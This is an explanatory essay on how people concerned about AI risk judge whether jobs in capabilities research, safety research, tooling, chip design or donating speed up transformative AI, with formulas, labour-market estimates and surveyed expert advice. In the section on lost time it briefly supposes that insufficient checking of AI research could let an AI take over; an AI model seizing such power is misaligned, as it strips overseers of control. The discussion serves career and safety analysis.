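# Which jobs speed up AI: how people worried about AI risk compare capabilities research, safety research, tooling, chip design and donating

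## The choice, and how the effect of a job is counted

Some people who know how to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe it may cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. They have to decide what to do with their skills, and the employers who want those skills include the companies whose work worries them most. A small literature discusses this choice, much of it written by people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers.

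Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models. They offer two kinds of research job. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research aims to make them behave as intended and to find and reduce their dangers. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, suggests government institutes, nonprofits and university groups as other places to do safety research. People can also work less directly on the models, by building general machine-learning tools or designing chips. Someone with a high salary in any field can earn to give, which means choosing a job for its pay and donating a large part of it. Someone already at a lab can quit publicly, as several safety staff at OpenAI did in spring 2024.

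People who worry about speeding up AI are concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably safe. Until it arrives, researchers can work on that problem and governments can pass laws, so anyone who makes it arrive sooner leaves them less time. 80,000 Hours thinks the great majority of jobs at frontier labs do this, even jobs in sales and fundraising, because they help the company grow. Some people doubt the danger itself, including Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. Others share the worry but think one engineer barely changes when transformative AI arrives. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people about jobs that advance AI for its *Anonymous advice*, and one of the 11 who replied anonymously took this view. Still others suspect that slower progress now would only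 make later progress more sudden.

### Five parts of one sum

A job can change the outcome in five ways. The person may do safety work. They may cause acceleration, the amount of time by which transformative AI arrives earlier because of what they do. They may influence their employer, for instance by persuading it to test a model for longer before release. They build up career capital, which covers the skills, contacts, credentials and money that a job gives a person for later use. And they may give money away. In one line:

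effect of a job = S + I + C + M − (r × A)

S is safety work, I is influence, C is career capital and M is money given away, all measured in years of an average safety worker's output. A is acceleration, measured in hours. The exchange rate r is the number of those years of safety work needed to offset one hour of earlier arrival.

When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, he publicly weighed most of these terms in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He expected the design work itself to reduce risk and expected to learn a great deal. He also thought that a frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders cannot, such as setting an example in how to test for danger. His concerns were that Anthropic plays a part in speeding up AI and races its competitors, that shares in the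 company might bias a person's judgement, and that a job there might make it harder to speak freely. He took the job and said that it might be the wrong decision.

| Part | Natural unit | How well anyone can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work done | Years of work | The time easily, its value poorly |
| Acceleration caused | Hours of earlier arrival | Only by estimate, from the person's share of all AI progress |
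| Influence on the employer | None agreed | Hardly at all |
| Career capital | None agreed | Partly, from later jobs and pay |
| Money given away | Dollars | Exactly, though not what it achieves |

The parts of a job's effect that are easy to measure may not be the largest. One respondent to 80,000 Hours argued that much of the good safety researchers do comes from their influence on their field and organisation rather than from their research. Influence and career capital can also be negative, since a company may change the views of an employee who hoped to change it. Career capital matters only through the later safety work, influence or donations it makes possible, so adding it to a total that already includes those would count the same benefit twice.

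### Counterfactual impact and replaceability

A job's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes it and what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the post and saved many of the same patients, so the surgeon's counterfactual impact is probably fewer than 100 lives saved.

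Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if this person declined it. In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that replaceability typically makes a person's direct impact close to zero, and it later apologised for this. Replaceability only makes the true impact smaller than the apparent one, so a job that appears to do a lot of harm may still do so after accounting for it.

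Donations are the least replaceable part of a job's effect. Few people give away 30% or more of their income, so whoever else took the job would very probably not have donated that money. Influence may also be hard to replace if the next candidate is not worried about AI risk. Whether someone else would have done the same safety work, or sped up AI as much, depends on the labour market.

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* examines how many more jobs of a certain kind come to exist when one more person is willing to do them. The newcomer pushes the wage down very slightly. At the lower wage, some workers leave for other fields and employers want a few more people, but only the employers' response adds to total employment.

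The size of each response depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity of labour changes when the wage changes by 1%. Write e_d for the size of the elasticity of demand (employers) and e_s for that of supply (workers). If the wage falls by x%, employers take on e_d × x% more people, while e_s × x% of the workers drop out. Together the new posts and the vacated ones must make room for exactly one newcomer, so total employment rises by

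e_d / (e_d + e_s)

The blogger Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, uses the same fraction for the share of the gains that goes to applicants.

Suppose that e_d is 1. If workers are reluctant to change fields and e_s is 0.5, the newcomer adds 1 / 1.5, or 0.67 of a worker. If they move easily and e_s is 4, the newcomer adds 1 / 5, or 0.2 of a worker, and the other 0.8 is offset by people who go elsewhere. These figures are averages, since one applicant among thousands usually won't change any wages. A thousand applicants would, and each accounts for a thousandth of their combined effect.

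Economists have few good estimates to put into the formula. 80,000 Hours cites two for the elasticity of the supply of nurses to individual hospitals: Sullivan in 1989 found between 1.3 and 3.8, and Staiger and colleagues in 2010 found 0.1. If e_d is set to 1 for illustration, one more nurse willing to work at a hospital would add between 0.21 and 0.91 of a nurse there. For whole industries, 80,000 Hours offers only informed guesses. One more willing worker probably adds less than 0.5 of a worker in banking and consultancy, because workers there have many other options, and between 0.5 and 1 in charities, because people who work for charities strongly want to work there.

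Some employers, such as the trading firm Jane Street in Kuhn's example, hire everyone who is good enough, so a new recruit displaces nobody and the fraction approaches 1. A commenter on Kuhn's essay replied that the standard for "good enough" rises as a field fills, which lowers the fraction. The fraction may be towards the upper end at frontier labs. 80,000 Hours reads their high salaries and fast hiring as signs that they are short of talent, which weakens the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway.

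The formula also treats all workers as equally good, but the person who gets the offer is usually better than the runner-up, and this can matter more than the elasticities. Take the pessimistic case, in which the newcomer adds 0.2 of a worker, and suppose the newcomer does 1.3 times as much as each person displaced. The field gains 1.3 and loses 0.8, so the net gain is 0.5, two and a half times what the formula gives. Displaced researchers may also continue working elsewhere, at a rival lab or in safety research.

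### Acceleration as a length of time

In research, replacement often comes with a delay. If one person does not find an improvement, somebody else may find it some months later, so the first person's effect is to make it arrive sooner. This came up in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano defends early work on RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers). One reader argued that if others would have developed the method anyway, the work must have been roughly neutral. The reply was that doing things sooner matters a lot and is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture likewise rejects the idea that pushing capabilities matters little when others would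 soon do the same.

This is one reason to measure acceleration in time. Another is that it puts very different jobs, such as chip design and fundraising, on the same scale. It can also clear up disagreements. In the same discussion of RLHF, one commenter estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, which another thought was wildly high. But the first commenter put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was a rise of 2–5%. The second readily accepted a rise of that size, and guessed that it might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. They still disagreed about how directly that money was directed at advanced AI, and the first commenter was inclined to multiply its effect by three to five.

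The figure for one researcher is far smaller. A respondent to 80,000 Hours noted that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add 1/6,000 to the field. If progress simply followed headcount, a year of that researcher's work would bring transformative AI forward by 1/6,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half. Multiplying by 0.67 or 0.2 to allow for replacement leaves about an hour, or about 18 minutes. This is an illustration: the headcount is old, and progress does not simply follow headcount. Another respondent stressed that talent in AI is extremely concentrated, with top researchers and engineers single-handedly responsible for much of the total progress, in which case an hour and a half would be much too low for them.

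### What an hour of earlier arrival costs

One way to weigh those hours against safety work is to ask what the whole safety field would have done with them. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued in 2022 that delaying AI by a year gives everyone who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) an extra year. By the same reasoning, a person who speeds AI up takes time from all of them.

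*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field at about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The whole field therefore does as much work in about eight hours of calendar time (1/1,100 of a year) as an average member does in a year. A job that brings transformative AI forward by eight hours loses one worker's year of safety work, so r is one-eighth per hour. The illustrative researcher above, at an hour and a half, would cancel a little under a fifth of one safety worker's year of work, before any allowance for replacement.

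The headcount is a rough estimate based largely on team pages, LinkedIn and intuition. One commenter suspected that the true number of technical researchers was 50–100% higher, which would cut the eight hours to five or six.

A larger uncertainty is whether an hour of the field's time just before transformative AI is worth as much as an hour today. Larsen and colleagues think it is worth much more, because the field will be bigger, will know more and may have AI assistants. They find it plausible that a year of alignment research with such assistants is worth five to ten times as much as a year without them. But they don't apply that full multiplier to every delay, because they think slowing ordinary capabilities research adds time without the extra value of pausing once powerful assistants exist.

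Some problems also have to be solved one step at a time, so hiring more people can't make up for lost years. A respondent to 80,000 Hours imagined a problem that takes 20 years to solve without a highly advanced AI to study and 10 years with one, in a world that survives only five years after building it. Work on that problem has to begin well before the AI arrives, so losing time does a lot of harm and r should be high. Another respondent thought the harm was far smaller, because shortening timelines today sacrifices little safety compared with being better placed when the critical period comes. A third pointed out that if the AI arrived earlier, fewer companies might be building such systems at the dangerous moment. If that benefit were large enough, r could be negative.

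The exchange rate between progress in capabilities and progress in alignment is a judgement, because nobody has a measurement that would settle it, and career advice can depend on it. One respondent encouraged people early in their careers to take technical jobs at AI labs, even assuming that capabilities work does net harm. The respondent added that this advice would probably change for anyone confident that a month's advance in capabilities does much more harm than a month's advance in alignment research does good.

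## A 2022 ranking of jobs from most to least harmful

Most people who face this choice start by asking whether a particular employer is safe to join, rather than by working out hours of acceleration. In 2022 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where many people who worry about AI post, opened a thread for that question. The contributor often talked to developers who did not want to hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), but neither the contributor nor the developers could tell which companies would hasten it. The employers discussed ranged from the chip maker Next Silicon to arXiv, the free archive of research papers.

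One person answered with a ranking of whole classes of work, from worst to best:

1. Capabilities work at companies that are trying to build AGI, such as Google Brain, DeepMind (the two have since merged) and OpenAI. This rung included self-described alignment companies that really do capabilities research, but not the teams inside big labs that do genuine alignment research.
2. Pioneering machine-learning research at a general technology company such as Facebook, which was not necessarily trying to build AGI but pushed the field forward all the same.
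3. General machine-learning tools, such as the programming framework PyTorch; computer hardware designed for machine learning; and companies like Scale AI, which supplies training data.
4. "Somewhere deep below that", making money for the parent companies (Facebook, Microsoft, Google) or investing in them, along with some general computer engineering.
5. Other work, combined with donating a reasonable part of one's income to charity or to alignment projects. The author judged this probably net positive.

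The author gave no numbers and thought the matter was not complicated: people whose research pushes the boundary of AI should stop.

### What others in the thread replied

Another commenter wanted people to avoid far more than this. Apart from one or two research groups, that person would not contribute to AI or to anything AI needs, including hardware, operating systems, compilers (programs that turn written code into machine instructions) and even methods of organising software projects. The advice applied only if refusing did not put a worried person at a significant disadvantage to colleagues who don't worry. In the commenter's view, someone who had spent three years getting good at compilers should carry on if that paid best, because a higher income would make them more influential. A second reader called this a cop-out unless the person gives some of the money away, and thought even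 1% would probably do.

The same commenter compared AI research to Napoleon's army. In France around 1807, a young man without noble birth had few routes to status and security, and the army was the best of them, but it was killing people across Europe. In the commenter's view, such a man should have stayed out, even if he hoped to limit the damage from inside. He should also have avoided learning skills that mainly the army would pay for, and considered joining any movement to ban it that had a chance. Developers who stay out of AI research today would give up much less than he would have, because the economy offers them many other jobs. The commenter also doubted that people can stay independent of those around them. For about 28 years, the commenter kept seeing doctors whose advice was plainly bad, and stopped only after noticing that the advice changed the commenter's behaviour anyway.

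One commenter gave the opposite advice, to join whichever company will make you best at machine learning. They argued that stopping AI would require everyone to coordinate at once, so one person who refuses such a job gives up a career for almost no benefit. They also thought that a small group of thoughtful people will probably solve alignment, and that skill raises your chance of being one of them. Google, OpenAI and a thousand other companies hire somebody every day, they said, and it is better that they hire somebody who worries about AI risk. They added that if you see the company do something reckless, you must complain, leak to the press or "chain yourself to the server".

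Readers voted this comment down until the forum hid it. One reader replied that working for such companies was a fairly sure way to get dangerous AI faster, and that people can build skills elsewhere. Another asked what would happen if everyone followed the advice, and compared following it to joining the SS to reform it.

Another participant worried that the hostility creates false consensuses on both sides. A forum user can easily write that a company is harmful, but defending the company can take its employees a good deal of time and trouble, so they stay away. Forum readers then come to believe that everyone agrees about the company, and its staff come to believe that the forum is not worth talking to. A moderator responded by letting readers vote separately on whether a comment was worth reading and whether they agreed with it. The ranking came out of the same discussion, and probably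 few capabilities researchers, whose work it ranked most harmful, were there to contest it.

The ranking's author also argued with a critic about whether anyone can do safety research without advancing capabilities. The critic said nobody knows how to build an aligned AI, so learning how must advance the field, and telling worried people to stop would remove the people who care most from that research. The author thought the two kinds of work were fairly distinct, with most things that make OpenAI more money counting as capabilities work and efforts to understand what happens inside a model counting as safety work. The critic guessed the overlap was large, because stopping a model from producing racist text and stopping a more powerful one from killing people may be much the same problem.

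In a 2023 discussion on the same subject, one researcher proposed settling such cases by applying the method and measuring whether it improves a safety score, a general capability score or both. An opponent pointed to Hyena Hierarchy, a model design that might let AI handle much longer texts, whose inventors cite research on understanding models' inner workings.

### The rule behind the ranking

The ranking's author did not state a formula, but most of the order follows from a simple one:

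acceleration from a year of work = 8,766 hours × w × s × k

The first number is the length of a year. The importance of the input, w, is the fraction of AI progress that comes from whatever the person helps to supply, such as algorithms or chips. The person's share, s, is the fraction of a year's supply that they provide. The last factor, k, is the fraction of their contribution that nobody else would have made.

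Someone who buys shares in Microsoft supplies very little of the money behind AI, and other investors would have bought the shares anyway, so both s and k are tiny. That puts investing far down the list, as in the 2022 ranking. The rule also ranks compilers low, even though AI cannot do without them, because improvements in compilers probably account for little of each year's progress. Advising people to join a lab because it will hire someone anyway assumes that k is close to zero, which the economics of replacement does not support.

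The earlier calculation of an hour and a half for one of 6,000 researchers left out the first factor, w, which is the same as setting it to 1. Research ideas are only one of the things that make AI better, so the true w must be lower.

### Computing power, algorithms and data

Researchers usually divide AI progress between the computing power (compute) that developers use to train a model and how efficiently they use it. If a new method reaches the old performance with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a 2013 review by Grace, which found that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware in chess, Go, physics simulation and other fields. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.83 times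 a year.

Efficiency multiplies compute, so their contributions add up only on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor h, the share of progress that comes from efficiency is

w = ln h / (ln g + ln h)

The compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. The table combines that figure with several estimates of h. It is illustrative because the estimates cover different periods and some leave out the later stages of training.

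| Estimate of yearly efficiency gain | Share from efficiency | Share from compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 34% | 66% |
| 2.83× (Ho and colleagues) | 42% | 58% |
| 10× (Epoch AI, best guess) | 62% | 38% |
| 2× to 50× (Epoch AI, 80% interval) | 33% to 73% | 67% to 27% |

With the first three rows, the hour and a half falls to between 30 and 54 minutes. The best guess and its wide interval come from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter piece giving its author's own view. The author found published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year and called the evidence shoddy. Some estimates may only appear to agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three that imply efficiency doubles every six to eight months, and argues that two concern the cost of training models and the third the cost of running them.

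Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model, swapped its components for older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, the changes made the model 7.9 times as efficient as one built on the LSTM, an older design, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times.

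They then trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolated to a 2023 training budget, the results imply a 352-fold gain from switching to transformers, another 3.7-fold from dividing compute better between larger models and more training text, and about 2.6-fold from everything else they counted. These gains multiply to 3,360-fold, and the first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

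If these figures are right, much of what looks like steady invention is two ideas yielding larger gains as developers bought more chips. Ordinary improvements at a top-rung lab would then matter less than the ranking implies, and chips would matter more. But Epoch AI points out that the result extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude of compute. The study also stops in 2023, before the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this move was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, so large algorithmic gains did not end with the transformer.

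If algorithms need compute to be useful, the split between the two becomes ambiguous. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme model in which capability equals T × min(Q, T), where T is training compute and Q is the quality of the algorithms. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling Q alone leaves it at 10,000, doubling T alone raises it to 20,000, and doubling both raises it to 40,000. In this model, an algorithms researcher's work adds nothing until more chips arrive, and then it adds a great deal. So w depends on which input is scarce when the person works, and a historical average can be badly wrong. The paper also raises the possibility that researchers found algorithms suited to huge compute budgets because budgets were growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

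Data complicates the split further, because most estimates count better training data as better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and a tenfold gain each year would make the later model a million times as efficient. Their designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of the gain, though he sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and to text written by other models. Learning from another model can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, for example, learned from another model and kept 97% of that model's abilities, using 3% of the compute.

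Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. A simple reading of the results is that most progress in those years came from better data, but Patel and Han call that reading naive. Gundlach and colleagues note that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, which is too little to explain gains of thousands of times. But Epoch AI observes that models improved during a recent year when training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms that depend on scale.

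The ranking places data suppliers third, alongside makers of general tools. If most gains in efficiency come from data, these suppliers and the people inside labs who filter and write training text should rank higher. Surge AI, a data supplier, has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

### How far the pace has changed

The rule measures a person's work against a year of progress, and AI now progresses more in a year than it did in 2022. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code.

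*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to these data, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. For example, an idea that lowers the loss by 0.001 would have saved about 17 days at the old pace but saves just over two days at the new one. One engineer's year of work therefore saves less time than it did, unless the engineer now finds seven times as many improvements.

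A lasting new pace may explain less of the change than the lines suggest. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, with spare computing power waiting. OpenAI also attributes the jump mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. If this is right, OpenAI has already made up some of the time it lost, so someone who had fixed its pretraining in 2024 would have brought today's models forward by less than the length of the delay. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it.

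Pretraining loss also misses a large part of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Anyone who judged jobs by their effect on pretraining loss would have given almost no credit to the researchers behind reasoning models.

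The 2022 ranking left out one input, AI itself. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. More compute did not explain the change, and METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. If AI does a growing part of the research, the human part of w shrinks and the part for chips probably grows, because the AI doing the research runs on them.

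### Where the ranking rests on intention

The author put Facebook's researchers on the second rung, below DeepMind's, because Facebook was not necessarily trying to build AGI. The rule does not support that gap, since an algorithm speeds up AI equally whatever its inventor's employer wanted. Intention can still be useful evidence, because a company that aims at AGI will choose projects that lead there and use the results quickly. Another participant called the non-safety side of DeepMind one of the worst places to work, citing both its direct aim at AGI and its record of progress towards it. The record is better evidence, so a company with a strong record belongs on the first rung even if its aim is modest.

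The ranking puts designing chips for machine learning on the third rung and more general computer engineering on the fourth. The rule gives the same order if general products are mostly used outside AI, since less of each engineer's work then contributes to AI. But compute supplies between a third and two-thirds of AI progress, so the rule ranks chip designers below researchers only if each designer accounts for a smaller share of compute than each researcher does of research, or is easier to replace.

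The bottom rung depends on donations, which the rule does not count, and a capabilities researcher on the top rung can donate as well.

Some people care about intention for its own sake. The 2023 discussion opened with a request that people stop pushing the frontier of capabilities "directly and purposefully". The request exempted alignment researchers who do so as a side effect they regret. One reader objected that nobody who read it would think it applied to them, since everyone can describe their own work that way. The rule avoids this problem because the hours count whether the effect is intended or regretted.

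A participant in the 2022 thread wanted to separate refusing a job because the work feels tainted from refusing it because that leads to better results. The first reason can turn into the second if many people refuse together, because companies that behave badly then struggle to hire. The participant imagined researchers and engineers signing a pledge to work only for organisations that meet set safety standards, so that companies could see how much the people they want to hire care about those standards. Collective refusal is also the best argument for staying out of Napoleon's army. One recruit hardly changed the size of the army, and the three factors, applied to him alone, would have put the harm of enlisting close to zero. The effect of his refusal depended on how many others refused too.

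## What surveyed experts advise about jobs that advance AI

Around the time of the 2022 ranking, 80,000 Hours asked a similar question of the 22 people it considered best informed: if you want to reduce AI risk, should you take a job that also advances AI capabilities? It knew they held a range of views, and it published the 11 anonymous replies in full. The advice is old enough that one respondent discusses the release of GPT-4, in March 2023, as a future event.

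The replies can't show how common each opinion is among experts, because the charity sought a range of views and half of the people it asked did not answer. Readers also can't tell which respondents work at labs and may have reasons to defend such jobs. The charity claims only that the answers probably represent the range of views among well-informed people. The answers are most useful for their reasoning, but when people chosen for their different views agree, that is some evidence for the view they share.

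### Acceleration as the main effect

One respondent expected humanity to kill itself if it builds AGI well before learning how to direct it, because the most mistakenly optimistic developer will release a dangerous system first. The respondent thought that capabilities research hastens this outcome, and that this harm completely outweighs benefits such as knowing the state of the art or influencing colleagues. Taking the job would also weaken the message that conscientious people send by refusing together. In the terms used earlier, the exchange rate r is so high that nothing else in the sum can offset it.

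Another respondent saw no plan for surviving AGI, but still did not tell everyone to leave AI. They advised finding a company that doesn't push the frontier, publish its research, release its code or draw newcomers into the field. Secrecy matters because a published improvement speeds up every lab, not just the one that made it. The respondent who expected humanity to kill itself would also accept capabilities research by a private team focused on alignment, but warned that teams that promise to become secretive later usually publish enough clues beforehand for others to follow.

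One respondent, who stressed how concentrated talent is, argued that a very talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has double the impact, because the choice both slows capabilities and speeds up safety. On the rough figures given earlier, the illustrative average capabilities researcher cancels about 0.18 years of one safety worker's effort each year. Moving that researcher to safety therefore gains the equivalent of about 1.18 years of safety work, of which one year is the researcher's own new work. The impact doubles only for someone who speeds up AI by about eight hours a year, five or six times the average, which a few top researchers may well do.

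### Skills worth more than the harm

Other respondents thought an ordinary employee's contribution to acceleration does too little harm to decide whether to take a job. One believed the effective altruism community worries too much about this harm, and that better safety research by the employer, more influence and more career capital can easily outweigh one engineer's effect. The respondent who encouraged people early in their careers to take technical jobs at labs limited the argument to junior staff. They also suggested asking to join the safety team, or steering a capabilities job towards safety projects once hired.

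One respondent gave a broader reason for people worried about AI risk to work in many areas of AI. Safety researchers have repeatedly adopted subjects they once considered marginal, such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Subjects that look like capabilities research today, such as continuous learning, may also become important to safety. People worried about AI risk who already know those subjects well could then apply their knowledge to safety. Engineers outside the safety teams will also have to put safety ideas into practice, so it helps if some of them care about safety.

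These respondents still objected to some jobs. The one who encouraged junior engineers thought it was probably bad to raise money for a lab, or to publicise its capabilities in a way that creates hype, unless the person really trusts the lab. Such work speeds up AI a great deal and teaches little that is useful for safety. The respondent who saw no plan for surviving AGI also objected to making AI look exciting and profitable. These two respondents disagreed about almost everything else, so their advice against hype is some of the most dependable in the survey.

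### Bottlenecks and publication

Some respondents doubted that the label "capabilities" is much help in judging whether work is harmful. One supported amplification, a safety method in which people use AI assistants to supervise tasks too hard for them to judge alone, even though it is closely tied to capabilities. Another pointed out that pure safety work can also do harm. It might hide signs of a later danger, or make a company willing to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

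The most detailed reply proposed a test: work probably makes AGI arrive sooner if it removes a bottleneck that is currently holding AGI back. The main example was more efficient training of large models with a broad understanding of the world, through better designs, training methods or hardware. An improvement matters less if it depends on the quirks of today's machines or if others are already doing much the same. The test fits the rule behind the ranking that an input counts for more when it is scarce.

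The respondent would then ask whether the result will encourage others to spend more on large models, whether it helps alignment researchers, and who will see it. Another question is whether it only makes existing models more useful, without improving their understanding of the world. The respondent concluded that removing bottlenecks and publishing the results is probably harmful, but not obviously so, and advised people to avoid such work unless it clearly helps alignment or they take careful precautions, even if they would learn a lot from it. By these criteria, the respondent considered most academic machine learning acceptable and said students can choose whatever teaches them the most.

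This advice conflicts with the encouragement to junior engineers. A new recruit would learn a great deal on a team that makes large models cheaper to train, which is work that people should avoid according to the test. The conflict is smaller if juniors achieve little in their first years, but then they have to change teams once they become good at the job.

### Good faith between labs

One respondent thought the outcome depends mainly on whether the first two to five labs to develop transformative AI can deal honestly with each other and the public. Labs that trust each other could agree on rules and prevent many smaller labs from forming and acting rashly. So an employee who builds that trust may do more good than harm, even while working on capabilities.

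The respondent suggested a unit for measuring contributions to good faith. One lab's leaders may think there is some chance that a rival would turn on them if it got transformative AI first. An employee who lowers that estimate by 1%, without deceiving anyone, makes a 1% contribution. The respondent considered 1% significant and 10% more than enough to justify a capabilities job, but thought 0.1% might be too little. The respondent did not specify whether these are percentage points. If the estimate starts at 40%, a 1% contribution could lower it to 39% or only to 39.6%.

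The respondent made an exception for a stroke of genius that would bring AGI forward by six months, and said the employee should probably keep it secret. Six months is 3,000 times as much as the illustrative average researcher speeds up AGI in a year. The respondent also advised people who doubt their ability to read social situations to stay out of capabilities research altogether. That may exclude nearly everyone, because nobody can observe a lab's private estimate of its rival's intentions to within 1%.

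The labs watch each other closely. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that in 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in capabilities, and that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind agreed. But the companies feared that a joint slowdown would break competition law. A slowdown may therefore require trust between labs, but that trust may not be enough to produce one.

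### Lost time and overhang

The respondents most opposed to capabilities research worried mainly about losing time for safety research. Better models, though, can help with that research and may eventually do most of it. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) in 2024, told 80,000 Hours that companies will rely on AI more and more in their safety plans. If so, losing a year of human research today may matter less than it seems. But companies first have to find a way to trust what the AI produces. Checking everything slows them down, and checking too little could give the AI the power to take over. People need time before that point to work out how to check the AI's work, so losing time now still matters.

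According to the overhang argument, slowing down now can make later progress more dangerous. An overhang is unused capacity, such as computing power that nobody is yet using to train large models. Suppose labs stopped training larger models for two years while their stock of chips kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the rate at which training compute has grown. The next model could then use about 17 times as much compute as the last, and people would miss the intermediate models they might have studied and adapted to.

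Money can create an overhang too. The respondent who proposed the bottleneck test argued that if companies spend heavily on large models early, they have less room to increase spending suddenly around the time of AGI. The same respondent thought this benefit was limited, because spending more also pays for research that removes bottlenecks, some alignment research doesn't need the most capable models, and the alignment field grows partly on its own.

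The overhang argument is also hard to use for companies that buy chips as fast as they can. OpenAI has argued that developing and releasing AI quickly gives society time to adapt. 80,000 Hours replies that the large computing ventures of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, undermine this reasoning in OpenAI's case, because they add computing capacity that could make later progress sudden. The overhang argument could still justify faster work on algorithms while the supply of chips grows regardless, but it doesn't support working to make more or better chips.

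By 2026 much less chipmaking capacity was idle. That May, 80,000 Hours cofounder Benjamin Todd said on *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that AI had almost used up the world's existing capacity to make chips. Further growth would need new factories, which take longer. But AI progress could still jump using the chips already installed. Todd told 80,000 Hours in the same month that once AI can do AI research, each company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers, and that five years of progress might then take one. Heavy early spending has paid for the chips these AI researchers would run on, so it may have made the final stage faster, the opposite of the effect promised in the argument.

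### Career capital on a short horizon

The main reason respondents gave for accepting a job that does some harm was career capital. Whether that reason holds depends on how long the person has to use the career capital. In the podcast, Todd estimated that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive makes up for that year in roughly four or five years.

The calculation is easy to generalise. Let g be the gain in productivity and T the number of years, including the year of training, in which the person's work can still matter. Training pays if

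(T − 1) × (1 + g) > T, or T > 1 + 1/g

If someone trains in a capabilities job, the job also speeds up AI, which cancels c years of safety work, so the condition becomes T > 1 + (1 + c)/g. The table is illustrative and uses c = 0.18, the figure for the average researcher.

| Gain in productivity | Years needed if training does no harm | Years needed if it is a capabilities job |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 | 6.9 |
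| 50% | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.2 |

For an average researcher, the harm done while learning matters much less than the time left afterwards. The table weights every year equally, so if the last years before transformative AI matter most, training becomes worthwhile sooner than the table shows.

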